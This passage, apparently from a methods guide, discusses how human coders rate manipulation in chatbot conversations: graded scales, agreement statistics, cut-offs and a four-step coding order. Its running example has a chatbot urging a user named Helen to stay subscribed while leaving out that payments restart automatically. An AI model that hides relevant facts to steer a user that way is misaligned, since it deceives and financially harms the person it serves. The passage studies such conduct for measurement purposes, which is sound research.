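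A yes-or-no label is easy to count but gives a slightly inflated compliment the same code as an invented policy. Graded scores preserve the difference if coders use the scale the same way. *CogManip* had 14 people score 1,680 conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. Some people's totals ranged from 0 to 120, while most of the model judge's fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for these differences in how the scale was used, the human and model scores correlated at 0.46. The two sets of scores therefore shared only about 21% of their variation, though the researchers call the correlation strong evidence of consistency.

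Coders disagree on shorter scales too. Shen and colleagues had two coders rate how manipulative 17 conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the coders chose the same number for only six. Their alpha, a measure of agreement, was still 0.61 because the version used gives credit for ratings that are close.

Clear descriptions of each level should help coders. Tan and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 3, on which 1 means mild risk, 2 means clear harmful help and 3 means explicit scamming or exploitation. A similar scale for constraint could run from 0, for a message that is easy to ignore, to 3, for one that leaves no acceptable alternative.

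Researchers often need to turn ratings into a yes or no, and the result depends on the cut-off. Contro and colleagues collected ratings on a seven-point scale, averaged them, and counted a tactic as present if the average was at least 4. With a higher cut-off, fewer conversations would have counted as manipulative. If a team publishes the original ratings, others can test a different cut-off.

### A coding order

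These problems suggest that coders should answer the easier questions first and leave the overall judgment until last:

1. **Tactic.** Mark the words that try to influence the user and name every tactic in them, or write "none". This needs only the transcript.
2. **Degree of constraint.** Score how costly or difficult the message makes it seem to refuse, from 0 to 3. Record what the user is refusing, because message 2 urges Helen to cancel in time while message 7 urges her to stay.
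3. **Deception and disclosure.** Using the operator's records where possible, note whether the claims are true, what the chatbot left out, whether it disclosed its aim and whose interest it served. Allow "can't tell" for each answer.
4. **Overall judgment.** Decide whether the message is manipulative, and then whether the whole conversation is. State which account of manipulation the coders should use.

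For message 6, a coder would write "consultation" and score the constraint as 0. In the third step, the coder would learn from the records that payments restart automatically and that the chatbot didn't mention it. The coder could then call the message manipulative and give the reason. Another coder who thinks Helen should have expected the payments to restart could accept the first three answers and still disagree with the final judgment.

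Several datasets use the opposite order. The coders for *SELF-PERCEPT* and *CLAIM* first decided whether a dialogue was manipulative and named tactics only if it was. This saves work, but it leaves the legitimate dialogues without tactic labels, so researchers can't use the data to measure how often a rule based on tactics would flag innocent messages, such as the two honest warnings to Helen.

Putting the judgment last also has a drawback, because a coder who has just recorded a threat may feel bound to call the message manipulative. A team can test for this by asking other coders to judge a sample of the conversations without seeing the earlier labels. It should also measure agreement separately at each step. If coders agree on the tactics and the facts but not on the judgment, they probably have different ideas of manipulation, and clearer definitions of the tactics won't help.
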